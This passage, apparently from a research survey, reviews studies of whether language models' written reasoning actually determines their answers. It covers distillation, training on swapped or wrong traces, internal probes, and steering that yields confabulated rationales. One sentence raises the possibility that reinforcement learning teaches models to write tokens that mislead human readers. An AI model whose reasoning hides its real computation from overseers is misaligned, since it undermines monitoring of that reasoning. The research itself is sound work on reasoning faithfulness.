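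The LSAT's analytical questions, which are logic puzzles about ordering and grouping, make a fairer comparison because both models score about the same on them when answering directly. A trace adds 2 points to the instruction-tuned model's score and 43 to the distilled model's, so at least 43% of the distilled model's answers must have changed. On GPQA, where the direct scores are also close, reasoning again helps the distilled model more, adding 23 points compared with 11 for the instruction-tuned model.

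RL-trained models benefit at least as much from traces on the analytical questions. QwQ-32B rises from 40% to 93% and Qwen3-32B from 32% to 89%, so they rely heavily on traces for some tasks despite their low average flip rate.

Even the fairer comparison doesn't show what distillation taught the model. The model may have learned to use written reasoning better, or it may only write better reasoning, which the instruction-tuned model could have used equally well. Giving each model the other's traces would help separate these explanations, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested each model only on its own traces.

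### What the distilled models learned from

The three kinds of model also differ in other parts of their training. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing ones on about 800,000 examples selected with DeepSeek-R1, without running RL on them. DeepSeek did use RL to train R1 itself.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 800,000 examples. About 600,000 contain reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code. The developers sampled several responses per question from a partly trained version of the model, kept only the correct ones and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens. The other 200,000 examples cover writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. Some of those examples also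 include a trace, but simple greetings don't.

A model trained on such data gets almost no practice answering hard questions without reasoning first, which would explain the poor direct answers. It also misses the training on human feedback that instruction-tuned models receive. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that a model not trained to write reasoning that people like may use its traces mainly to work out the answer. They also suggest that learning worked procedures in mathematics and code may help a model reason about everyday questions. They tested neither idea, so the gap between 65% and 25% can't be attributed to the traces alone.

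### Corrupting the trace in models with the same base

Fu and colleagues kept the trace but corrupted it. They compared the same two 32-billion-parameter models on six tasks: addition, multiplication, competition mathematics and three sets of logic questions. As in the earlier GPT-3.5 experiments, they either put random content into the reasoning or added a wrong suggestion to the prompt. They measured each fall in accuracy as a share of the largest possible fall, so that a model with higher initial accuracy wouldn't automatically seem more dependent.

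Distillation raised average accuracy from 76% to 84% but barely changed the effect of corrupted reasoning. Each model showed a causal chain, in which only the trace affects the answer, on three of the six tasks. Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation improves performance but not the causal structure.

On the other three tasks, both models fell into the full-connection category, in which both the trace and the suggestion affect the answer. Corrupting the trace therefore had a significant effect on all six tasks in both models, so this conclusion does not mean that distilled models ignore their traces. Both models were also swayed by wrong suggestions, but this effect shrank with distillation, from an average of 5.3% of the possible fall to 2.5%.

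The categories also depend on very small differences. In the distilled model, the wrong suggestion had a 2.2% effect on addition, which was not statistically significant, and a 2.3% effect on multiplication, which was. Addition therefore counts as a causal chain and multiplication as full connection.

Models trained with RL did better by this standard. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 each showed a causal chain on five of six tasks. Fu and colleagues describe QwQ-32B as relying almost entirely on RL, while DeepSeek-R1 combines RL with SFT. These results seem to contradict the low flip rate that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found for RL-trained models.

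The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. Models of this kind first write a long trace between tags, then a shorter explanation, then the answer, and Fu and colleagues edited the trace and the explanation separately. On addition, random content in DeepSeek-R1's long trace lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.4%, but random content in the explanation lowered it to 27.8%. The long trace may still have affected the answer by shaping the explanation, which the researchers held fixed when they edited the trace. In the two distilled Qwen models they tested, editing the long trace had a significant effect on most tasks, so on those tasks the answers still depended on the trace even when the explanation was present.

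### When the answer forms inside the model

If distillation made models work out their answers in their written reasoning, the internal signs of an answer should appear at about the same time as the written answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven benchmarks with nine models, including matched pairs of Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen models at three sizes.

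They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to get probabilities for the next token. After each reasoning step, they read off the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if it exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. Timing agreement is the share of steps at which both have happened or neither has. For example, if the probability passes 0.3 at step 3 of a ten-step trace and the answer first appears in the text at step 8, steps 3 to 7 are mismatches and the agreement is 0.5.

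Across all models and benchmarks, agreement averaged 0.619. The matched pairs show no consistent effect of distillation:

| Size | Qwen2.5-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.724 | 0.719 | −0.005 |
| 14B | 0.501 | 0.557 | +0.056 |
| 32B | 0.663 | 0.557 | −0.106 |
| 32B, without MMLU-Pro | 0.624 | 0.612 | −0.012 |

The 32B result comes almost entirely from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where agreement is 0.897 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.231 for the distilled one. The nine models split into two groups on this benchmark, one near 0.9 and the other at about 0.25 or below. The 7B and 32B Qwen2.5-Instruct models are in the high group and the 14B model is in the low one. This split within one family, which doesn't follow model size, looks more like a quirk of the measurement than an effect of training.

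Li and colleagues also sorted about 168,000 mismatches by pattern. In 58%, which they call confabulated steps, the probability had stopped moving while the model kept writing. In another 20% ("hidden reasoning"), the probability jumped with no matching change in the text. In about 16% ("contradictory states"), the internal reading and the text disagreed with high confidence. The rest were mostly temporary disagreements that resolved without comment, plus a few cases in which the model committed to an answer at least two steps before writing it.

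Distillation changed this mix little at 7B. At 14B, the average number of mismatches per question fell from 24.2 to 14.7. At 32B, the share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while the share of contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. But the number of confabulated steps fell only slightly, from 10,096 to 9,674. Their share dropped mainly because the number of contradictory states grew sixfold, from 1,246 to 7,480.

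In some cases of "contradictory states", the trace supported one answer while the model internally favored another. But the category overlaps almost completely with early commitment (the two scores had a correlation of 0.937), so much of the increase may come from the larger distilled model reaching the correct answer internally before writing it.

A model that commits to an answer early may still need its trace. On ProsQA, a planning task that involves finding a path through a network of made-up categories, the models that also answered directly scored near zero without a trace and above 94% with one. Their timing agreement was still below 0.35. The direct scores may be too low for the same reason as on CommonsenseQA, but a model could also need a few early steps to find the answer and then write many unnecessary ones.

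Li and colleagues therefore ran two intervention tests on confabulated steps. In the truncation test, they cut 2,088 traces at a confabulated step and asked for an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same trace, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The comparison with random cuts is biased toward the researchers' interpretation because they chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer had its highest probability. A cut there should do better whether or not other steps matter.

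The text-replacement test replaced one step in a trace with text of the same length from another question and left the rest unchanged. Replacing a confabulated step in 1,733 traces changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered accuracy by about 2 points. This is better evidence that models make little use of confabulated steps, but the small drop from replacing other steps suggests that a single step rarely matters much in these traces.

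Li and colleagues' intervention tests measure how much models depend on their reasoning, but they don't show whether distillation increases that dependence, because the results are grouped by task and model size, with distilled models and the others combined. The study compares its matched pairs only on timing.

### Fine-tuning without traces

Some of the evidence that fine-tuning makes models depend less on their reasoning comes from training on data without traces. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical questions, commonsense reading questions or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained on answers alone, except with GSM8K, where they included the worked steps because answers alone failed to raise accuracy.

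The models were then asked to reason, and their traces were cut short, paraphrased or partly replaced with filler. Dependence on the traces fell mainly in Llama models trained on the medical or commonsense questions, and changed little in the GPT models. Llama models trained on GSM8K depended on their traces more than those trained on the other two sets. That fits the idea that training on worked steps keeps models dependent on their traces, but GSM8K also differs from the other sets in subject matter.

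The traces also got worse. When asked about a patient with a painful eye, the fine-tuned Llama repeated almost the same sentence about pain and blurred vision at every step. Cutting such a trace short removes nothing that could change the answer, so the model may still have been able to use good reasoning even though it no longer wrote any.

Bao and colleagues found a smaller decline in Mistral-7B after general instruction tuning, a kind of SFT that teaches a model to follow many types of request. Corrupted or improved traces changed accuracy by an average of 20.4 points in the base model and 17.9 points after SFT. The effect of changing the instructions or adding a wrong suggestion rose from 11.1 to 15.6 points. Further training on human preferences reduced that effect to 6.6 points, but also reduced the effect of the trace to 13.8 points.

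After SFT, the trace's effect fell from 16.4 to 9.1 points on multiplication but only from 49.6 to 49.0 on GSM8K. When Bao and colleagues instead put two worked examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, the trace's average effect rose from 20.8 to 25.1 points. SFT can therefore shift a model towards the direct path from question to answer, but these results don't show that SFT on reasoning traces does so.

Training without traces can also stop a reasoning model from writing them. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions. The targets contained a short explanation and an answer but no tagged trace. After three passes through the data, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B wrote no valid traces (complete, non-empty and separable from the answer) on chemistry questions, but their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%.

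A small change in the format of the training examples could determine whether a model kept its traces. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost all its chemistry traces when the examples left out the reasoning tags, but kept 71% when they included an empty pair of tags. Qwen3-8B was more stable overall without the tags. Since the targets still explained the answer before giving it, some reasoning may have moved from the tagged trace into the response. The experiment therefore measures the loss of a separate trace more directly than the loss of all written reasoning.

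The loss of reasoning traces spread to other subjects and seems to have hurt accuracy there. After chemistry training with empty tags, Qwen3-8B wrote valid traces for only 60% of GSM8K questions. It answered 98% of those questions correctly but only 80% of all questions, which implies about 53% accuracy where the trace was missing or invalid. The model may have dropped its trace more often on harder questions, so the gap doesn't prove that the missing reasoning caused the errors.

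Adding traces to the training data usually prevented the collapse, but not always. When Twist and colleagues trained on traces written by GPT-5 mini, R1-Distill-Llama-8B kept nearly all its traces on every benchmark. But Olmo-3-7B produced complete traces on only 24% of chemistry questions, compared with about 60% after training without traces. In most of its failures, it began a trace but didn't finish it properly.

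### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict comes from how the experiments test dependence on the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare a model's answers before and after reasoning, so a model that is bad at answering directly will seem very dependent. Fu and colleagues corrupt the trace but let the model read it. This difference also explains how RL-trained models can have a low flip rate in the first study and respond strongly to the trace in the second. A capable model may work out that a train arrives at 17:25 without writing any steps, yet answer 17:15 when its trace contains the error "35 + 50 = 75".

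The studies also used different tasks. Fu and colleagues used arithmetic, mathematics and formal logic, where a corrupted number or step can easily lead to a wrong answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues took most of their questions from datasets on which chain of thought had previously helped little. The declines in the Lobo and Bao studies mostly followed training without reasoning traces, so they don't contradict the results for distilled models.

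No one has established why timing agreement rose with distillation at 14B and fell at 32B, or whether the fall would still appear with a better measurement on MMLU-Pro. Lobo and colleagues suggest that the GPT models changed less than Llama because larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a task. But they trained the GPT models through OpenAI's service, and they trained a compressed version of Llama by adding a small set of new parameters, so the difference in training method could also explain the result.

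The most useful missing comparison would train two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with traces and one with answers alone, and then corrupt the same traces in both. Twist and colleagues come closest, since they trained the same models on the same chemistry questions with and without a teacher's traces. They measured whether the models still wrote traces, but not whether the answers depended on them.

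## Do models learn from what the traces say or from their form?

Models learn from both the content and the form of their training traces, and how much each matters depends on the task. On some tasks, a model does about as well after training on traces from other problems as it does after training on correct ones. On problems that need a long chain of calculations, correct traces help a lot and traces from other problems don't help. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that deliberately corrupt the training traces and compare the accuracy of the resulting models.

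Some researchers pair each question and its correct answer with a trace from a different question. That trace contains no information about the answer, so reading it can't help the model predict the answer during training. Others use traces in which a teacher model made mistakes, and keep the teacher's wrong answers. Those answers usually follow from the faulty steps, and a model that solved the question correctly would fail to predict them, so reading the trace helps a lot.

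### Traces from the wrong maze

Checking every step of a trace written in ordinary prose is hard. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by using the records of a search algorithm as traces. The task is to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid of free cells and walls. The algorithm, A*, keeps a list of cells to explore. It repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of two numbers: the steps taken to reach it and an estimate of the steps still needed, here the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Each entry in the trace records a cell being added to the list or picked from it, and gives both numbers.

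A program can replay such a trace. It rejects the trace if, for example, a step enters a wall or closes a cell that was never on the list, or if the trace never reaches the goal. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

The researchers trained the models, which had about 380 million parameters, from scratch rather than fine-tuning them. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct paths. One model's training data included no traces, another's included the correct traces, and a third's included "swapped" traces, which the researchers had shuffled among the mazes. The table gives the share of test mazes for which each model found a correct path.

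| Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training (no loops) | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops, many short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| No loops, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. It wrote a search through some other maze and then gave a correct path through the maze in the prompt. In a second set of models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% on mazes of the same kind, while the one trained on correct traces scored 56.2%. A repeat with different starting weights gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

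Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces, using a smaller training set. Accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered when nearly all were swapped. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained on a mixture may do worse because it can't learn a single rule for how much to rely on the trace.

Correct training traces did not guarantee valid output either. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the correct paths had a valid trace. But when the researchers trained a model on shorter searches and tested it on the longest ones, it solved only 16.2% of the mazes, and barely half of its correct paths had a valid trace. In about 8% of outputs from the main model trained on correct traces, the search followed all the rules but the final path contradicted the search.

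Reinforcement learning then improved the answers but not the traces. The swapped-trace model's accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but it still produced no valid traces. For the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Unrelated traces could help in at least two ways. They still contain general facts about mazes, such as which coordinates are neighbours, which a model that starts from random weights has to learn. They also let the network process the maze over thousands of extra tokens before it answers.

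A test on a pretrained model gives some support to the idea that models learn general facts from the traces. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes, with traces in structured English. On familiar mazes it scored 99.7% after training on answers alone, 100.0% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On mazes with long corridors the scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. The researchers regard this as largely consistent with their main result, because swapped traces took the model far above the 1.3% it scored before fine-tuning. But training on answers alone did this too, and swapped traces gave no improvement over it. Correct traces clearly helped on the mazes with long corridors. The researchers also note that the model may have seen maze problems before and only needed to learn the answer format.

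### School mathematics with checkable steps

Training on swapped traces works much worse in a task that needs more calculation. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a synthetic set of word problems modelled on grade-school mathematics, in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Each problem defines quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh, and the model has to work out one of them. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22.

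The problem generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check whether each step of a trace uses the right quantities and gets the correct sum. In one example, two quantities both equal 21, and a step that uses the wrong one fails the check even though its total is correct.

The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces, and tested them on 4,096 problems at each length. The share of correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Over the same lengths, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 83.3% and then 58.0%.

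On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers had an invalid trace. The program couldn't parse 352 of these traces, and another 377 had a step that used the wrong quantities. In 353 of those 377, the error didn't change the final number. The wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or led to the same result in 234 cases, and a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error in 119. A model that relied completely on its trace would still have answered these 353 problems correctly, so a correct answer after an invalid trace is weak evidence that the model found the answer some other way.

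Puduppully and colleagues then trained more models on damaged traces. Some models received traces from other problems. For others, the researchers scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of each correct trace into a single unreadable block.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
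| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the models with swapped traces or no traces almost never succeeded beyond 15 operations. Two runs with correct traces differed by about ten points at 23 operations, so small gaps in the last column are meaningless.

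Swapped traces gave slightly lower accuracy than no traces. The model that wrote swapped traces still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, presumably because the network can do that much without writing anything down. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the maze results differ because the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas longer word problems need more steps in sequence. The content of the trace starts to matter when the network can no longer do the whole calculation without writing steps down.

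The scrambled traces show that a trace can be useful without being valid. None of the traces from the models trained on them passed the checker, yet the model trained with 30% of sentences scrambled solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces. However, the checker fails a whole trace for its unreadable opening, even though the rest is ordinary calculation that the model may well use. The scrambled opening also keeps the names and numbers from the original sentences.

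A trace's usefulness is separate from its validity because usefulness depends on what the model can already do, while validity depends only on the problem. A model that already knows the answer to 2 + 3 gains nothing from a valid derivation of it, but may need a long calculation to solve a harder problem, even if one mislabelled quantity makes that calculation invalid. On problems with 23 operations, training on correct traces added 40 points over training without them, although almost a third of the correct answers came with an invalid trace.

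A model can also pick up features of the traces that look like signs of planning. iGSM models compute only the quantities a question needs, as their training traces did, and earlier researchers had taken this as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, 40% of its 15-operation traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

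They also kept the text of a problem but asked the original model about a different quantity. In training, the question had always been about the last quantity in a chain of dependencies. With the new question, the model sometimes still calculated towards the end of that chain, and 89–97% of its unnecessary steps were steps towards it. This affected only a few per cent of correctly answered problems in the standard setting, so the model mostly adjusted to the new question.

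### Traces that end in a wrong answer

Traces with wrong answers can be almost as good for training as traces with correct ones, though developers usually throw them away. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They fine-tuned separate copies of four models on each set.

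On five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong traces achieved 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the training gain of those trained on correct traces. With the standard loss, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with correct traces and 43.2% with wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained slightly less from wrong traces, rising from 17.5% to 26.7%, compared with 29.2% for correct ones. The pattern was similar with Gemma3-12B-it as the teacher, and when the teacher wrote longer traces.

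Yu and colleagues explain this with their "behavioural hypothesis", which holds that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise knowledge it already has, by breaking problems down and keeping a long derivation going. In one of their examples, the model has to multiply the fractions 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 502. The faulty trace still demonstrates the method, with a correct explanation of the cancellation, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and ends with 503/2.

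Two further experiments support this view. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points on the problems for which it had trained on wrong answers, so it had not simply memorised those answers. Qwen3-8B-Base gained about as much from traces for 444 problems it could already solve as from traces for 3,000 random ones. On the benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base's chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose only from 62.8% to about 70%, while the average accuracy of a single attempt more than doubled. Much of the gain therefore came from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

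The study has no models trained on answers alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traces. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, many of the wrong traces are also nearly correct, with one wrong sum or index. Their result is good evidence that models tolerate small mistakes in training traces, but it provides little evidence about traces that are wrong throughout.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared training on correct traces, wrong traces and solutions written by people. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote both kinds of trace. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% after training on human solutions, 38% with correct traces and 40% with wrong ones. On harder competition problems, the figures were 17%, 23% and 19%, in the same order. These are the best scores at any point in training, and the harder test has only 500 questions, so the two-point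 lead of wrong traces over human solutions on that test is weak evidence that wrong traces are better.

One explanation Chandra and colleagues offer is that traces with wrong answers contain many correct steps. They read ten such traces by the Gemma teacher and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the teacher counted some combinations twice when working out how many ways there were to choose four courses from a list, but still reached the right total of 9. The reasoning in the two sets may therefore have differed less in quality than the answers suggest.

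To test how much error in the traces a model can tolerate, the researchers had the teacher write solutions that were wrong from beginning to end, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its correct traces. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were. The untrained model scored 12%, so training only on flawed traces made it less accurate, even though the traces looked like solutions.

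Correctness also mattered in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones. A nearly right method is of little use in this game because only an exact sequence of operations reaches the target.

### Closeness to the student and the habits of the teacher

Chandra and colleagues' other explanation is that model-written traces are easier to learn from because they resemble what the student would write itself. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on human solutions but only 0.57 to 0.58 on the teacher's traces, whether correct or wrong. To test this, the researchers had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Gemma-2-9B scored 37% after training on the paraphrases, compared with 30% for the originals and 34% for the teacher's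 own correct traces.

This is decent evidence that wording matters, but paraphrasing may have changed more than how close the traces were to the student's own output. The paraphrases were only slightly closer by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the model (3.87, down from 4.00). Closeness isn't enough for good results either, since the completely flawed traces also started with a loss of only 0.59 and gave the worst results of all.

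Even when every trace has the correct answer, a lower training loss can go with worse results. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compared two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, but all four student models did better with gpt-oss as the teacher. Three of them gained about 5 points on average across five benchmarks, and Llama3.1-8B scored 50.5% instead of 29.5%. Neither training longer nor allowing longer answers closed the gap.

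The researchers attribute the difference to how the two teachers search for a solution. DeepSeek-R1 often branches off to a new idea before following the last one very far, while gpt-oss tends to follow a single line of deduction. The students picked up these habits, and those taught by DeepSeek-R1 often got lost in side branches. When the researchers deleted random steps from the training traces, students of gpt-oss performed much worse, but students of DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. Removing the DeepSeek-R1 traces with the most frequent branching improved average accuracy by up to 3.6 points.

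This result limits the claim that form matters more than content. Student models copy a trace's search pattern, which is part of its form, whether or not it helps them. But the deletions suggest that gpt-oss traces work partly because each step builds on the one before, and a model can't learn that from how a solution looks alone.

### A passing phase of training

Correct answers with contradictory traces can also appear early in training and later disappear. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) followed small models trained from scratch on simple symbolic tasks. One task was to name the tallest of several invented people, and another was to sort them by height. The trace listed the relevant values before the answer. The models learned every individual fact, but the people in the test questions had never appeared in a training question that combined facts.

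The researchers measured the gap between final-answer accuracy, which counts every correct answer, and full-sequence accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if its trace is also correct. If final-answer accuracy is 70% and full-sequence accuracy is 50%, the gap is 20 points, so 20% of outputs have a correct answer after a wrong trace.

The gap was close to zero at first, when the models could neither answer correctly nor follow the procedure. It then grew to a peak and closed as the traces and answers became consistent. On harder tasks, the gap peaked higher and took longer to close. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the models found a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the procedure, and that stopping training too early could leave a model relying on that shortcut.

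Guessing and differences in scoring may explain some of the gap. A model that has to name the tallest of three people will be right a third of the time by guessing, whatever its trace contains. In the sorting task, the final-answer score gave credit for partly correct orders, while the full-sequence score did not. Like the checks on mazes and word problems, the gap measures how often traces are valid when the answers are correct, not whether the answers depend on the traces.

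Longer training doesn't always make correct answers much more likely to come with valid traces. When Puduppully and colleagues doubled the training of their iGSM model, the share of correct answers with a valid trace at 23 operations rose only from 68% to 71%. The symbolic tests used unfamiliar people but kept questions the same length as in training, whereas these word problems were longer than the training ones. More training on short problems may therefore do little to improve the traces for long ones.

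### What wrong traces can't tell us about dependence

A model that learns well from wrong traces may still use the traces it writes. These experiments corrupt the traces used for training, but testing whether a model's answers depend on its reasoning requires changing the trace it writes. In tests of that kind, distilled models' answers do respond to corrupted traces.

Training on traces with wrong answers may even strengthen a model's dependence on its reasoning. In Yu and colleagues' data, the same problem probably appears with several different wrong answers, so training rewards the student model for using the steps, as *CASE* describes. On a new problem, the student may then write a better trace than the ones it learned from and base its answer on that trace.

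Swapped traces encourage a model to disregard the words, because they have no connection with the answer, but the model may still need the tokens. At each position in the trace, the network can process the maze in the prompt and store partial results in its activations for later positions to use. Someone reading the trace wouldn't see this computation, because the words describe the wrong maze. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with meaningless filler tokens did almost as well as models with a chain of thought on a task whose parts can be computed in parallel, though filler didn't replace reasoning that has to proceed step by step.

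Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers could also teach a model to choose tokens that are informative to itself but misleading to a reader. Nothing in the maze study shows that this happened.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the same research group as the maze study, makes a similar distinction. It objects to treating traces as explanations that people can interpret, but explicitly leaves open how the tokens help the model.

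To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to take a model trained on swapped traces, keep the maze fixed and edit the trace before the model answers. They could replace it with another trace of the same length that the model wrote for a different maze, or they could remove it. The likely results are:

| How the model reaches its answer | Another trace of the same length | No trace |
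|---|---|---|
| It ignores the trace | No change | No change |
| It uses the positions for computation, whatever the words | No change | Accuracy falls |
| It uses information in the choice of tokens | Answers change | Accuracy falls |

Valmeekam and colleagues didn't run this test, and Puduppully and colleagues say their experiments don't measure whether the computation follows the trace. Removing the trace would need care, because this model, like the distilled ones, has had little practice in answering directly. Shortening the trace in stages, or replacing it with filler of various lengths, would help to separate the effect of less computation from that of too little practice.

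## When is the written reasoning only a rationale for an answer already chosen?

Written reasoning is most likely to be a post-hoc rationale when the model could have given the same answer without it. A trace is a post-hoc rationale if the model chose its answer before writing the trace and the trace then had no effect on that answer. Many experiments support only the first of these claims, which doesn't establish the second, because a model can lean towards an answer from the start and still abandon it if its reasoning supports a different one.

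### The model can already answer directly

A model that can answer a question directly gains little by working the answer out again, and may even do better to keep its first answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, give the example of a simple question whose trace contains a mistake. A helpful model should ignore the mistake and answer correctly, but it would then fail an intervention test of whether it used its reasoning.

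Cox and colleagues looked for early answers in five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a statement followed from a short logic puzzle. Every question was effectively a yes-or-no question.

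Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at that colon, before it had written anything. Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations that preceded a final "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. On 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activations at the colon lined up with w, and tested whether this predicted the answer the model gave after reasoning. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

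They also ran two intervention tests on 50 correct answers for each model and task. In one, they replaced the trace with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the trace so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the average accuracy gain and the range of the other results across the five models.

| Task | Average gain from trace (points) | AUC before the trace | Answers changed, trace removed | Answers changed, misleading trace |
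|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | −0.2 | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sports | +9.4 | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic puzzles | +9.7 | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the final answer could be read almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the models rarely needed the trace to reach it. But a misleading trace reversed most of their answers about anachronisms. The traces could therefore change an answer the models already had, even though they normally just confirmed it.

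A trace can still be useful when the model has an early answer. On the sports questions, the probe predicted most final answers, yet reasoning raised accuracy almost as much as on the logic puzzles. The removal test also looks too lenient. On the logic puzzles, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% with a trace and 72.4% without one, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have changed when the trace was removed, but none of the 50 did. The two conditions used different prompts, and Cox and colleagues note that the removal test still showed the model worked examples with reasoning, which may have made the test easier.

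### Steering the early answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Cox and colleagues also changed the activations. While the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, they added a multiple of w to the activations x at every token:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w.$$

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The control was an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than the control, especially in the two largest models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which were less affected by random pushes. The control also flipped many answers, generally levelling off at around 50%, the rate expected from a model guessing between two options.

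The steered models usually wrote reasoning to go with the wrong answer. In one sports question, a model that had first reasoned correctly about Lionel Messi wrote that he is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where the conclusion follows from false premises. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, one model repeated a puzzle's statement that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged that statement implausible.

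Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows that the model's reasoning is intact, because the model has to choose falsehoods that fit its conclusion. They also take non-entailment as a sign that the answer can bypass the trace. In a random sample of 200 steered traces, GPT-5 mini labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as hallucination, where the premises are false and the conclusion doesn't follow either. Hallucination became more common as the steering got stronger. Damaged reasoning would explain that pattern well, which is a problem for both arguments.

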